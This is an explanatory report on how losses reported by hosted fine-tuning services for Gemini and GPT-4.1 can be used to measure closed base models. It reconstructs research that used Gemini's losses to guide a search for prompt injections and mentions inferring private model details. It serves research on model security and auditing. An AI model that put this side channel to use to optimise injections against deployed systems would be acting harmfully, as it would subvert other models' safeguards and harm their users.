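# What Fine-Tuning Loss Values Reveal About a Closed Base Model

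## What a fine-tuning service reports, and what a loss value means

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of a particular task, such as sorting complaints or answering in a fixed format. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and copy the model. Companies that keep their models' weights secret often sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on its own computers, and the customer uses that copy over the internet without receiving its weights. During training, the service reports the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the customer's examples.

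Customers need the loss to judge whether training is going well. The loss is also computed directly from the closed model's probabilities, and if the customer chooses settings that barely change the weights, it describes the model as the company built it. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) obtained losses from Google's Gemini models this way and used them to search for text that makes Gemini follow planted instructions. Loss values might also provide evidence about details that companies keep private, such as which model they are serving, what texts they trained it on, and how large its internal vectors are. All of these uses depend on knowing what the reported loss measures.

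### A training job from the customer's side

A job on OpenAI's service starts with a text file. Each line is one example, a short conversation containing a user's prompt and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The customer names the model to train and may then set the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples the model processes before its weights change), and the learning rate (how far each change moves the weights).

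OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises customers to leave the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate multiplier at their defaults at first. OpenAI's *List fine-tuning jobs* gives permitted ranges of 1 to 50 epochs, batches of 1 to 256 examples, and any multiplier above zero. The multiplier scales a default learning rate that OpenAI chooses, so a customer who enters 0.01 knows that the weights will move a hundred times less than they would at a multiplier of 1, but not how far that is. Jobs can be tiny. In OpenAI's sample job, a run of ten epochs at a batch size of 1 took about fifteen minutes and processed 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words).

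Training goes in steps, one per batch. At each step the service runs the batch through the model, computes the loss, and uses it to adjust the weights. The service usually computes the loss before adjusting the weights, so the loss at the first step describes the original model whatever the learning rate. Later losses describe a model whose weights have changed, but a learning rate close to zero prevents nearly all of that change.

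Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, documents the output in most detail. Its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a results file with one row for each step, showing the training loss for that batch and the token accuracy, the share of tokens in the batch that the model predicted correctly. In Microsoft's example, the batch holds three answers of two tokens each and the model gets one token wrong, so the accuracy is 5 out of 6, or 0.83. A customer can also upload a file of validation examples. The service computes the same two measures on these but does not train on them. If the validation loss stops falling while the training loss keeps falling, that is a sign that the model is memorising the training file.

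A row in a fine-tuning results file can cover several training examples. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File*, a user asked why a job that should have gone through 12,000 examples (4,000 examples, three times each) had produced a file of only 1,500 rows. That is eight examples per row, so each loss in the file combines eight texts. Microsoft's rule for the automatic batch size, 0.2% of the training set, also gives eight for 4,000 examples.

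Other providers report similar measures. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists a "total loss" for each step, a token accuracy and the number of tokens predicted. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* describes a file with the training loss and a related measure called perplexity. But the number of such services is falling. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, deprecated its fine-tuning feature in September 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned before, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. A week later it will shut down GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 and one of the last it lets customers tune. Google Cloud still offers tuning for Gemini.

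### From token probabilities to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor for each token, as in the formula that Labunets and colleagues use:

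P(answer | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | prompt, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₘ are the answer's tokens, and the bar means "given". Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, and its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The loss is the log-probability with the sign reversed, so a bad prediction gives a large positive number.

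The full name of this measure is cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions, in this case the model's distribution over the next token and the "true" one. In a training example, the true distribution gives probability 1 to the token that actually comes next and 0 to all others, so the formula reduces to the negative log-probability of the right token. Few providers state this explicitly, but AWS's *Metrics for fine-tuning large language models in Autopilot* calls Autopilot's training and validation losses cross-entropy.

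Suppose the prompt is "Name an ocean" and the customer's answer, the target text, is "The Indian Ocean". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Target token | Probability, given everything before it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Indian | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Ocean | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Whole answer | 0.1 (the product) | 2.303 (the sum) |

The mean loss per token is 2.303 divided by 3, or 0.768.

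The model did not have to write anything for this calculation. At the second position, the most probable continuation might be "Pacific", and a model generating its own text would often have chosen it. The training software instead records the probability of "Indian", then supplies "The Indian" as the text so far and records the probability of "Ocean". Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing because the model always predicts the next word from the correct text, never from its own earlier choices. An outsider can therefore get a loss for any target text, such as a poem, a line of random characters, or a paragraph from a particular newspaper. The loss will be high if the model would hardly ever have produced the text.

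The probability of the whole answer is *e* raised to the power of minus the summed loss. In the example, *e* to the power of −2.303 is 0.1. The same operation on the mean loss gives a typical probability per token (strictly, the geometric mean), here 0.464. To recover the probability of the whole answer from the mean loss, one must first multiply the mean by the number of tokens, and providers do not always state which tokens they count. Someone who believed that the answer had four tokens instead of three would turn a mean loss of 0.768 into a probability of 0.046, less than half the true figure. Perplexity, which AWS reports beside the loss, is *e* raised to the mean loss. In the example it is 2.15, as if the model had been choosing at each position among slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

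Fine-tuning services often don't say whether the loss they report is a sum or a mean. Microsoft defines the training loss only as "the loss for the training batch". Google's "total loss" could mean a sum or, as the phrase is sometimes used in machine-learning software, the main loss plus any extra terms. Sometimes the size of the values shows which it is. According to Cohere's *Understanding the Chat Fine-tuning Results*, a loss of around 11 indicates totally random performance. A model that guesses evenly among V tokens has a mean loss of ln V, which is 11.0 for a plausible vocabulary of 60,000 tokens. A summed loss for random guessing would grow with the length of the text, so Cohere's figure must be a mean per token.

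Batches add a further complication. Put the three-token answer above into a batch with a one-token answer of probability 0.9, whose loss is 0.105. Averaging over all four tokens gives 0.602, while averaging each answer first and then the two answers gives 0.436. Both are legitimate conventions, and neither result can be split back into its parts without more information. An outsider who wants the probability of one text will therefore want a batch size of 1, which OpenAI's published range permits. (Google later forbade it in the Gemini service that Labunets and colleagues had used.)

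The loss can also cover different sets of tokens. Labunets and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for training where the loss covers only the answer, and "instruction modelling" where it also covers the prompt. OpenAI and Microsoft let the customer exclude individual answers in a longer conversation by giving them a weight of 0. A chat service also wraps every message in formatting tokens that the customer never typed, some of which may count towards the loss. Gemini's documentation did not specify which tokens count, so Labunets and colleagues had to test how the reported loss behaves.

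### Which model the loss describes

In this report, as in providers' own usage, the "base model" is the model a customer selects for fine-tuning, as it stands before that customer's training. Researchers often use the term for the raw model that comes out of pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict very large amounts of text. Hosted services seldom offer raw models for fine-tuning. OpenAI once let customers fine-tune two, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but ended new training runs on them under an August 2024 notice in its *Deprecations*. The models on its more recent fine-tuning list, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, had all been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. A customer can also start from a model they have already fine-tuned, which then becomes the base model.

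So a low loss may mean that the model saw the text in pretraining, or that later training taught it to answer in that style, and the loss alone does not show which. Loss is also harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. Google's supervised tuning leaves out the intermediate reasoning, so the loss measures how probable the answer is directly after the prompt. In ordinary use, the same model might write a page of reasoning first, which could make the probability of that answer quite different.

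The training method, however, helps the outsider. Microsoft and Google train an adapter, a comparatively small set of additional numbers that modifies what the original weights compute, instead of retraining all the weights of these models. In Microsoft's method, low-rank adaptation, the adapter normally contributes nothing at first. If its contribution stays at zero, the losses come from the original model alone.

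### What a loss adds to text-only access

People usually use a closed model by sending it a prompt and reading the reply. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities. When Labunets and colleagues surveyed providers, OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the twenty most probable tokens at each position, Cohere and GooseAI returned them for the entire vocabulary, and others returned none.

A list of the top twenty tokens is of limited use for scoring a text of one's own choosing, because its values apply to the answer the model is writing. To score a different answer, the customer would have to steer the model along it one token at a time, and would get no value for any token outside the top twenty. Sampling is worse. Counting replies works for an answer with probability 0.1, which turns up about once in ten replies, but a hundred-token answer with the same mean loss as "The Indian Ocean"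 has a probability of about 1 in 10³³ and will never come up in practice. A fine-tuning service returns the loss for that answer as readily as for any other. However, it returns only a single number for each batch, not the rest of the distribution, so the customer can't see which tokens the model would have preferred.

Security researchers use the term "side channel" for an output that is meant for another purpose but lets an outsider infer something the system's owner did not mean to disclose. The classic cases come from cryptography, where the power a chip draws while encrypting a message can be enough to work out the secret key. The loss differs from these because the provider reports it deliberately. It becomes a side channel when a customer with no interest in training anything uses it to measure the original model.

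The literature on testing and auditing AI systems sorts access into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs, but not inspect its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines white-box access as full access, including the activations (the intermediate values a network computes), the gradients (how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights or the input) and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access lies between the two, but usage varies. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses the example of an interface that also returns the probability of an output, which is almost exactly what a loss provides. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*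 (2026) applies the term to a business that has the logs and prompts of a model it deploys but cannot see the model's internals.

Labunets and colleagues call a fine-tuning customer's access grey-box because the customer sees the loss, and that seems right on most of these definitions. The customer can fine-tune, which is on Charnock and colleagues' list of white-box powers, but doesn't get the activations or gradients that would normally come with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests a more practical scale, which measures access by how close it brings an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, resources aside. Losses alone leave a customer a long way from that. They still give more access than text alone, and Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can be enough to work out architectural details such as a model's hidden dimensions.

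## Gemini's reported loss when the weights barely move

In 2024 Google let customers fine-tune its Gemini models through the Gemini API, for software developers, and Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Labunets and colleagues took their loss readings from the Gemini API. Its customers submitted pairs of strings, each a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. They could set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. They could enter the learning rate directly, whereas OpenAI's customers enter a multiplier of a hidden default.

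Google's *Resource*, the reference page for tuned models, shows that the interface returned the step number, the epoch, the time and a value named "meanLoss" for each training step. The page defines meanLoss as the mean loss of the training examples in that step, so at a batch size of 1 it is the loss of a single example. Before working out how the service computed that loss, Labunets and colleagues had to make sure that the losses came from the Gemini model Google had built, not a copy that their own training had altered. Nobody can rerun these measurements on the same models, because the Gemini API lost its last tunable model in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

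### Why a tiny learning rate leaves the model unchanged

After each step, training software changes every trainable weight by the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so subtracting a multiple of it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is 3 (both numbers are invented). At a learning rate of 0.001, one of the two defaults that Google listed, the weight falls to 0.017. At a learning rate of 10⁻¹³, it should fall by 3 × 10⁻¹³, to 0.0199999999997. But 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for weights during training, cannot store that number, because near 0.02 the numbers it can store are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The update is about six thousand times smaller than this gap, so the result rounds back to the old weight. Another thousand updates of the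 same size would not move the weight either, because each one is rounded away separately.

The same thing happens sooner in 16-bit arithmetic, where engineers usually regard it as a defect. Narang, Diamos and colleagues explained in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) that an update can vanish in one common 16-bit format when the weight is at least 2,048 times larger than the update. When they trained a Mandarin speech model by updating 16-bit weights directly, they saw an 80% relative loss in accuracy compared with 32-bit updates. They fixed this by applying the updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights and using a 16-bit copy for the rest of the computation. The ratio of 2,048 is 2^11, because the 16-bit format has 11 binary digits of precision. A 32-bit number has 24, so its ratio is 2^24, or about 17 million.

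Most training software uses a more elaborate rule than the one above. The popular optimiser Adam, for instance, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, which makes the effect of rounding easier to predict. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight bits of precision, weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never move. That can freeze most of a model even at ordinary learning rates. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites work on small language models in which 77 to 98% of the weights stored in bf16 never changed during fine-tuning. By the same calculation, a learning rate of 10⁻¹³ in 32-bit arithmetic could move only weights smaller than about three millionths, which contribute very little to a model's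 output.

If Google trained an adapter here, as it does on Vertex AI, rounding would still erase the effect of such a small update, but at a later step. Some of the adapter's numbers probably started at exactly zero, and 32-bit arithmetic can store a change from zero to 10⁻¹³. The model then adds the adapter's output to the output of the original weights. An adapter whose numbers are around 10⁻¹³ adds roughly a ten-trillionth to values of ordinary size, and the sum rounds back to the original value.

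The method can work without rounding. For a small step under the plain rule, the loss on the example falls by about the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients. If that sum is 100 (again an invented number), a step at the default learning rate of 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.1 nats, which a customer would notice. A step at 10⁻¹³ lowers it by about 10⁻¹¹ nats. Labunets and colleagues print the Gemini losses to five decimal places, so a change that small would not show even in exact arithmetic.

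The software computes each step's loss before that step's update because it needs the loss to work out the gradient. Narang and colleagues' diagram of a training step shows a forward pass, a backward pass, then the update. A customer could therefore get the loss of one text by submitting a job with only that example, whatever the learning rate. However, Labunets and colleagues found that each job took between a few seconds and several minutes just to start. Anyone who wants thousands of loss readings has to put many examples into each job, and the weights then need to stay still from one example to the next.

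### The plateau

The argument so far rests on assumptions about Google's software that outsiders could not check, such as the number format and the optimiser. Labunets and colleagues tested the conclusion directly. They ran tuning jobs on the same set of distinct training examples at learning rates of about 10⁻⁴⁵, about 10⁻⁴⁴, and a series of higher values up to roughly 10⁻¹³, changing no other settings. Every job returned the same list of losses, down to the last digit that the interface reported.

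The range of learning rates covers thirty-two orders of magnitude, and even the highest, 10⁻¹³, is ten billion times smaller than the default of 0.001. If training at 10⁻¹³ had changed the model noticeably, training at 10⁻²⁰ would have changed it far less, and the losses would have differed. They did not, so any rate in the range gives the same losses as a rate of zero.

The interface rejected learning rates below roughly 10⁻⁴⁵, probably because the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Google seems to have required only that the learning rate be greater than zero.

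The losses might also have been identical because the service replaced every very small learning rate with a hidden minimum. But they stayed constant only up to a rate of roughly 10⁻¹³, so such a minimum could not have been much higher than that, and training at 10⁻¹³ is harmless for the reasons above.

The test is useful beyond Gemini because it does not require knowing the true learning rate. On a service that accepts only a multiplier, a customer can submit the same examples at several small multipliers and compare the losses. If the losses agree over a wide range, the multiplier is small enough, whatever the hidden default is.

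### The shuffled losses

A job with many examples returned a list of losses, and Labunets and colleagues tested whether the list followed the order of the examples. They submitted six examples with the same target text, in which one prompt appeared once, another twice and a third three times. They used a batch size of 1, a single epoch and a small learning rate. If the service had kept the order, the list would have shown one value once, then a different value twice, then another three times.

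The list did contain one value once, one value twice and one value three times, but not in that order, because the service had shuffled the examples before training. The test needed repeated texts because nobody outside Google knew in advance what loss any of them should have. Six different texts would have produced six unfamiliar numbers, with no way to tell whether they had been shuffled.

Training data is ordinarily shuffled, since a model can learn badly from data in a systematic order. Google's service used the same shuffled order for jobs with the same number of examples, even when the texts differed, and Labunets and colleagues concluded that it started its random number generator from a fixed value. An outsider who knew the order for jobs of a certain size could therefore match losses to texts in every later job of that size. Labunets and colleagues recovered the order with about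 7 to 8% of the positions wrong.

The six-example job also supports the result about the learning rate, although Labunets and colleagues do not mention this. The three copies of one example went through the model at three different steps and had the same loss. If the model had been learning, the later copies should have had lower losses than the first. This comparison within one job adds to the evidence from separate jobs that the model was not changing. The equal losses also suggest that the service was not using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have given each copy a slightly different loss.

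### What the number measured

Labunets and colleagues had established that the losses described the original model, but they still did not know what the losses measured. The value could have been the cross-entropy of the answer alone, or of the prompt and answer together. It could also have been a different kind of loss, such as a distillation loss, which measures how closely a model reproduces another model's probabilities.

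To find out, they needed an independent measurement of the probability Gemini assigned to a text. The Gemini API did not provide one, but Vertex AI reported an average log-probability for each response, which Google Cloud describes as a length-normalised score. They assumed that the score was the response's log-probability divided by its length in tokens, and that both interfaces served the same base model. They then multiplied the score by the number of tokens to get the log-probability of the whole response.

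For the first comparison, they gave Gemini three prompts that call for long answers. One asked for an essay on the benefits of exercise, one was about elves and fairies, and one asked for a detailed explanation and got an answer about transistors. They cut each answer to a series of increasing token lengths. At each length, they submitted the prompt and the shortened answer as a training example and compared the reported loss with the total from Vertex AI.

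Both quantities grew in proportion to the length of the answer, and the difference between them stayed nearly constant. The growth rules out a mean per token, which would have levelled off as the answer got longer. "meanLoss" was therefore summed over tokens and averaged over examples. This fits a post on Google's developer forum, *Fine-tuning gemini-1.5-flash*, in which Al_Shayda asked what the "points" were in a job whose loss had fallen from 229 to 65. Those values would be normal for sums over answers of perhaps a hundred tokens, but they are far too high for means per token, since random guessing among a million tokens gives a mean loss of only 13.8.

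The constant difference is the more informative result. It means that each additional token raised the reported loss by the same amount as the total from Vertex AI, so the loss contained the summed log-probability of the answer and did not, for example, count it double or at half weight. The difference was not zero, however, and it varied from prompt to prompt. Labunets and colleagues therefore proposed that the reported loss has two parts:

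reported loss = K(X) − log p(Y | X)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the answer, and K(X) is an offset that depends on the prompt and not on the answer.

Labunets and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign instead of the minus, so the loss equals K(X) plus the answer's length times its average log-probability. Taken literally, this would wrongly give improbable answers a low loss, because log-probabilities are never positive. The researchers evidently reversed the sign of Vertex AI's values before using them, since they describe the totals as growing with the answer's length, whereas raw log-probabilities become more negative as an answer gets longer. With the sign reversed, their formula is the same as the one above.

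### The ten-question regression

Because three prompts are a small sample, Labunets and colleagues ran a second test with ten open-ended questions. They cut all ten answers to the same length, collected the average log-probabilities from Vertex AI and the losses from the tuning interface, and fitted a straight line to the ten pairs of numbers. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. R² is 1 when all the points lie exactly on the line. They then repeated the fit with longer and longer answers.

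If the proposed formula is correct, R² should be low for short answers and approach 1 for long ones. The offset does not grow with the answer, so for a long answer it is a small part of the loss, and the differences between questions come almost entirely from the answers' log-probabilities. For a short answer, the offset can dominate. Labunets and colleagues express this as

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared offsets) / (l² × variance of the average log-probabilities)

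where l is the length of the answers in tokens.

The formula has two flaws, though neither affects the conclusion. R² is normally 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the total sum of squares, and a total sum of squares is the variance multiplied by the number of data points. With ten questions, the denominator should therefore be ten times larger than the one printed, unless "variance" here means a sum. The formula also treats the reported loss as a direct prediction of the log-probability, so that the entire offset counts as error. A fitted line can shift up or down to absorb the average offset, and only the variation of the offset between questions remains as error. If the offset is unrelated to the answer's log-probability, the expected value for a fitted line is

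R² = (l² × variance of the average log-probabilities) / (l² × variance of the average log-probabilities + variance of the offsets)

As a made-up example, suppose the offset has a standard deviation of 5 nats across questions, and the average log-probability per token has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. With 10-token answers, the total log-probability then has a standard deviation of 2 nats, and R² is 4 / (4 + 25), or 0.14. With 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the total is 20 nats and R² is 0.94. With 400 tokens, R² is above 0.99.

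The measured R² did approach 1 as the answers grew longer, and Labunets and colleagues call the correlation for long answers almost perfect. This is good evidence that the loss tracks the probability of a long answer, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because R² would also approach 1 if the loss counted every log-probability twice or had the opposite sign. The comparison with three prompts settles the scale and the sign. The sample is also small, at ten questions, and the repeated fits are not independent because each longer set of answers contains the shorter ones.

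### How far to trust the comparison

Both experiments depend on the assumption that the Gemini API and Vertex AI served the same model. There was some reason to doubt this, because one of the models that Labunets and colleagues tuned had a separate name, gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning, and Google might have altered it for tuning. But their results support the assumption. Two different models would give different probabilities to many of the tokens in a long answer, so the difference between the reported loss and Vertex AI's total would probably have drifted as the answer grew. It stayed nearly constant, so the two models were either the same or very similar, at least on those three prompts.

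The values from Vertex AI may themselves have been unreliable at times. A sample response in another forum post, *Get logprobs at output token level*, gives the greeting "Hello! How can I help you today?" with an average log-probability of −7.3. Its first token has a log-probability of about −0.0002, so the model was almost certain of it. If −7.3 were really the average over the nine or so tokens, the whole greeting would have had a probability below 10⁻²⁸, which is implausible for a stock phrase. In that response, at least, the figure was not a plain average over tokens. This problem does not seem to have affected Labunets and colleagues, because a faulty average would not have tracked the reported loss as the answers got longer.

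A more basic limitation is that Vertex AI gives log-probabilities only for text that Gemini generates. According to Google's guide to the feature, Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025), a customer can see the values for the tokens the model chose and for up to twenty alternatives at each position. The comparison therefore used only Gemini's own answers, which are fairly probable almost by definition. Nobody has checked the formula against independent values for texts that Gemini would hardly ever write, although the ability to score such texts is the main advantage of a loss over ordinary access. The formula very likely holds for such texts too, because cross-entropy treats probable and improbable tokens alike, but this is an inference from how training software normally works.

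The evidence that the offset depends only on the prompt is also incomplete. In the comparison with three prompts, Labunets and colleagues used a single answer for each prompt and cut it off at different points. The offset did not change with the length of the answer, but it might have differed for a completely different answer to the same prompt. The regression does not test this either, because it also used one answer per question.

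### What the offset might be

Labunets and colleagues could not explain K(X), but they suggest that the service may have computed the loss over the prompt as well as the answer, perhaps along with hidden tokens that Google's software adds to each example. Both ideas are plausible. The loss on the prompt's tokens would depend on the prompt and not on the answer, as the formula requires, and for GPT-4.1, some hidden formatting tokens do count towards the loss.

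The hidden tokens would have to come before the answer, though. A token that marks the end of the answer is very probable after a finished sentence and very improbable in the middle of one, so in the experiment with shortened answers its loss would have varied widely with where the cut fell. The near-constant difference suggests that the reported loss didn't include such a token. But Labunets and colleagues judged the difference to be nearly constant from plots of long answers, where variations of a few nats would be hard to see.

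Another possibility is that the two interfaces formatted the same prompt slightly differently. The Gemini tuning interface took plain strings and did not support the usual conversation format, whereas Vertex AI handled an ordinary request. The difference in formatting could change the probability of the first few words of an answer. Later words would depend mainly on the answer's own text, so the two sets of probabilities would agree there. The difference in probability would look constant for each prompt, but it would depend on how the answer began.

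Changing the prompt could have distinguished between these explanations. If the offset is the loss on the prompt, adding an unlikely sentence to the prompt should raise it by many nats, while adding a very predictable one should hardly change it. Vertex AI's tuning service now offers a simpler check, since it reports the number of predicted tokens at each step. If that number is larger than the number of tokens in the answers, the service is probably counting something besides the answers.

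### A worked example

Not knowing the offset matters less when two texts share a prompt. Labunets and colleagues print the losses for a prompt that asked Gemini to repeat the words "quick brown fox", paired with increasingly garbled answers:

| Target text | Reported loss | Increase over the previous row, in nats | How many times less probable than the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick brown fox | 16.08 | | |
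| Ham brown fox | 41.72 | 25.64 | 137 billion |
| Ham oss fox | 57.49 | 15.77 | 7 million |
| Ham ossgebnis. | 75.69 | 18.20 | 80 million |

The first value, 16.08, is difficult to interpret alone. If the offset were zero, the probability of the correct answer would be *e* to the power of −16.08, or about one in ten million. That is not credible for a capable model that has just been asked to repeat three words. Most of the 16.08 nats must therefore be offset. The offset for this prompt also can't be larger than 16.08, because the answer's own contribution to the loss can't be negative. (The prompt has about seven tokens, so an offset of nearly 16 nats would come to a little over 2 nats per token. That would be a normal loss for ordinary text, and it fits the idea that the service counted the prompt.)

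Subtracting the first loss from the second removes the offset:

[K(X) − log p("Ham brown fox" | X)] − [K(X) − log p("Quick brown fox" | X)] = 41.72 − 16.08 = 25.64

Only the difference between the two log-probabilities remains. Since *e* to the power of 25.64 is about 137 billion, Gemini gave "Quick brown fox" about 137 billion times the probability it gave "Ham brown fox".

The 25.64 nats combine the effect of the word "Ham" itself with its effect on the probabilities of "brown" and "fox", which now follow a different word. The result also depends on the offset being the same for both answers, which is plausible but untested. An error of 3 nats would change the probability ratio by a factor of about 20, but the garbled answer would still be far less probable.

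### Short answers and changing prompts

Subtraction works only if the prompt stays the same. Different prompts may have different offsets, so a lower loss can mean either a more probable answer or a smaller offset. The regression showed that this is a minor problem for long answers, but it could be serious for answers of two or three tokens.

Labunets and colleagues tested this case with three questions that have short, well-known answers: the breed of the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo (Great Dane), the first president of the United States (George Washington), and the name of the spy known as 007 (James Bond). They made ten variants of a question by adding a random token to the end, keeping only variants that Gemini still answered the same way. Then they found the variant with the lowest reported loss and checked its rank among the ten by Vertex AI's log-probabilities. They repeated this 100 times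 for each question, with new random tokens each time.

If the reported loss contained no information about the answer, the chosen variant would have had each of the ten ranks about ten times in 100, with an average rank of 5.5. Instead, for all three questions, it ranked mostly in the top few, though not always first.

The offset probably accounts for much of the error. Gemini already gave these answers probabilities close to 1, so an extra token at the end of the question could change their log-probabilities only slightly. The same token could change the offset a lot, especially if the offset includes the loss on the prompt, because random tokens are improbable and some are much more improbable than others. In that case, the losses would partly rank the variants by how natural the added token looked. Repeating the job would not average out this error, because the same prompt would get the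 same offset again.

The test covered only three easy questions, and every variant had to leave Gemini's answer unchanged, because otherwise Vertex AI would not have given a log-probability for that answer. The offset may be less of a problem for someone looking for a prompt that makes Gemini give a different answer, because the target text starts out improbable and a change to the prompt may alter its log-probability by many nats. Labunets and colleagues went on to search for this kind of prompt, in the form of prompt injections, and the losses were accurate enough to guide the search.

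## Two unseen tokens in GPT-4.1's reported loss

The loss that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1 is a mean per token that includes two tokens the customer never wrote. Jorio Cocola and James Chua worked this out in 2025, when the figures from OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not match what they expected from Microsoft's definitions, the most detailed they could find. They described it in a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish early results. The two extra tokens matter most for short answers, and a customer who overlooks them can easily think an answer is twice as probable as it is.

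### What the documentation leaves out

OpenAI's API reference lists a loss and a token accuracy for the training batch, the validation batch and the whole validation file, but describes each only as an optional number. Its supervised fine-tuning guide shows a sample result with a validation loss of 0.134 and an accuracy of 0.874, but does not explain how the service calculates either figure.

Customers noticed the gap well before GPT-4.1. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Loss Function in Fine Tuning*, a user tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo asked for the formula, and nobody could supply it. Someone replied with a quote from the documentation of OpenAI's older fine-tuning service, which explained token accuracy with the example Microsoft still uses, a batch of three two-token answers with one token wrong, but cautioned that it was speculative whether any of this still applied to the newer service.

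Microsoft's example counts only the tokens of the answers themselves. If OpenAI's service adds two tokens to each answer and the model predicts all of them correctly, the same batch has 11 correct tokens out of 12, and the accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.92. (Cocola and Chua ran their tests on OpenAI's own platform, so Microsoft's service might still calculate accuracy the way its documentation describes.)

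### The colour experiment

Labunets and colleagues checked Gemini's losses against log-probabilities from another Google service. Cocola and Chua instead trained GPT-4.1 until they knew what its probabilities had to be. They made four training sets of about 6,000 conversations each, in which the assistant answered only with the name of a colour. The first set used blue and green, the second added red, the third added black and white, and the fourth added gray. Each name is a single token for GPT-4.1, and the colours in a set appeared equally often. Training converged within two epochs at the default batch size and learning rate multiplier.

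The losses from these runs show which tokens OpenAI averages over. That depends on the training software and should be the same even when training barely changes the weights. The losses do not describe GPT-4.1 as OpenAI released it, because these runs changed the model's weights.

If the prompts contain no clue to the colour, the model minimises its average loss over k colours by giving each a probability of 1/k. With two colours, for instance, an even split gives an average loss of 0.693 nats, while probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.780. After training, the loss on the colour token should therefore be ln k.

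Now suppose that the service also counts two tokens that the model predicts almost surely. They add practically nothing to the total loss, but the service divides by three instead of one:

loss = (ln k + 0 + 0) / 3

Token accuracy changes in a similar way. A token counts as correct if it was the one the model found most probable. That will be true of the colour in about one case out of k, and of the two extra tokens every time:

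accuracy = (1/k + 1 + 1) / 3

The two extra tokens make a large difference to the expected results:

| Colours | Loss, colour token only | Loss with two extra tokens | Accuracy, colour token only | Accuracy with two extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.231 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 1.609 | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.733 |
| 6 | 1.792 | 0.597 | 0.167 | 0.722 |

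Cocola and Chua present the results as curves from OpenAI's dashboard and report that these confirm the predictions for two extra tokens on all four datasets. A different number of extra tokens would have produced quite different losses. For six colours, the loss would have been 0.896 with one extra token and 0.448 with three.

The accuracy is evidence against another explanation that the losses alone would allow, which is that OpenAI divides every loss by three for some unrelated reason. Dividing the losses would not affect the accuracy, so the accuracy for two colours would have been 0.5 instead of 0.83.

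The accuracy curves were noisy, which Cocola and Chua attributed to a batch size of about eight. A batch of eight answers has 24 counted tokens, including 16 extra tokens that are always correct. With two colours, the model gets four of the eight colours right on average, but three or five is also common, so the accuracy often moves between 0.79 and 0.88 from one step to the next. The loss should be much steadier, because a model that gives every colour the same probability has the same loss whichever colour comes up. The loss also separates the larger sets of colours better. From five to six colours, the predicted accuracy falls by only 0.011, while the predicted loss rises by 0.061.

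The validation file contained a single conversation, which offers a quicker way to count the extra tokens. When the model gets the colour wrong, only the extra tokens are correct, so with n of them the accuracy is n/(n + 1). The observed accuracy was 0.67, or 2/3, so n is 2. A single-conversation validation file is also useful for measuring the loss of one particular text, because the validation loss is then computed on that text alone, whatever the size of the training file and its batches.

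A customer who trains GPT-4.1 to answer "True" or "False" and sees an accuracy of 0.83 could easily conclude that the model has learned the task fairly well, when it is doing no better than chance. The older service also reported sequence accuracy, the share of answers in which the model predicted every token correctly. That would have been about 0.5 in this case, but OpenAI's current list of metrics omits it.

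### From a reported loss to a probability

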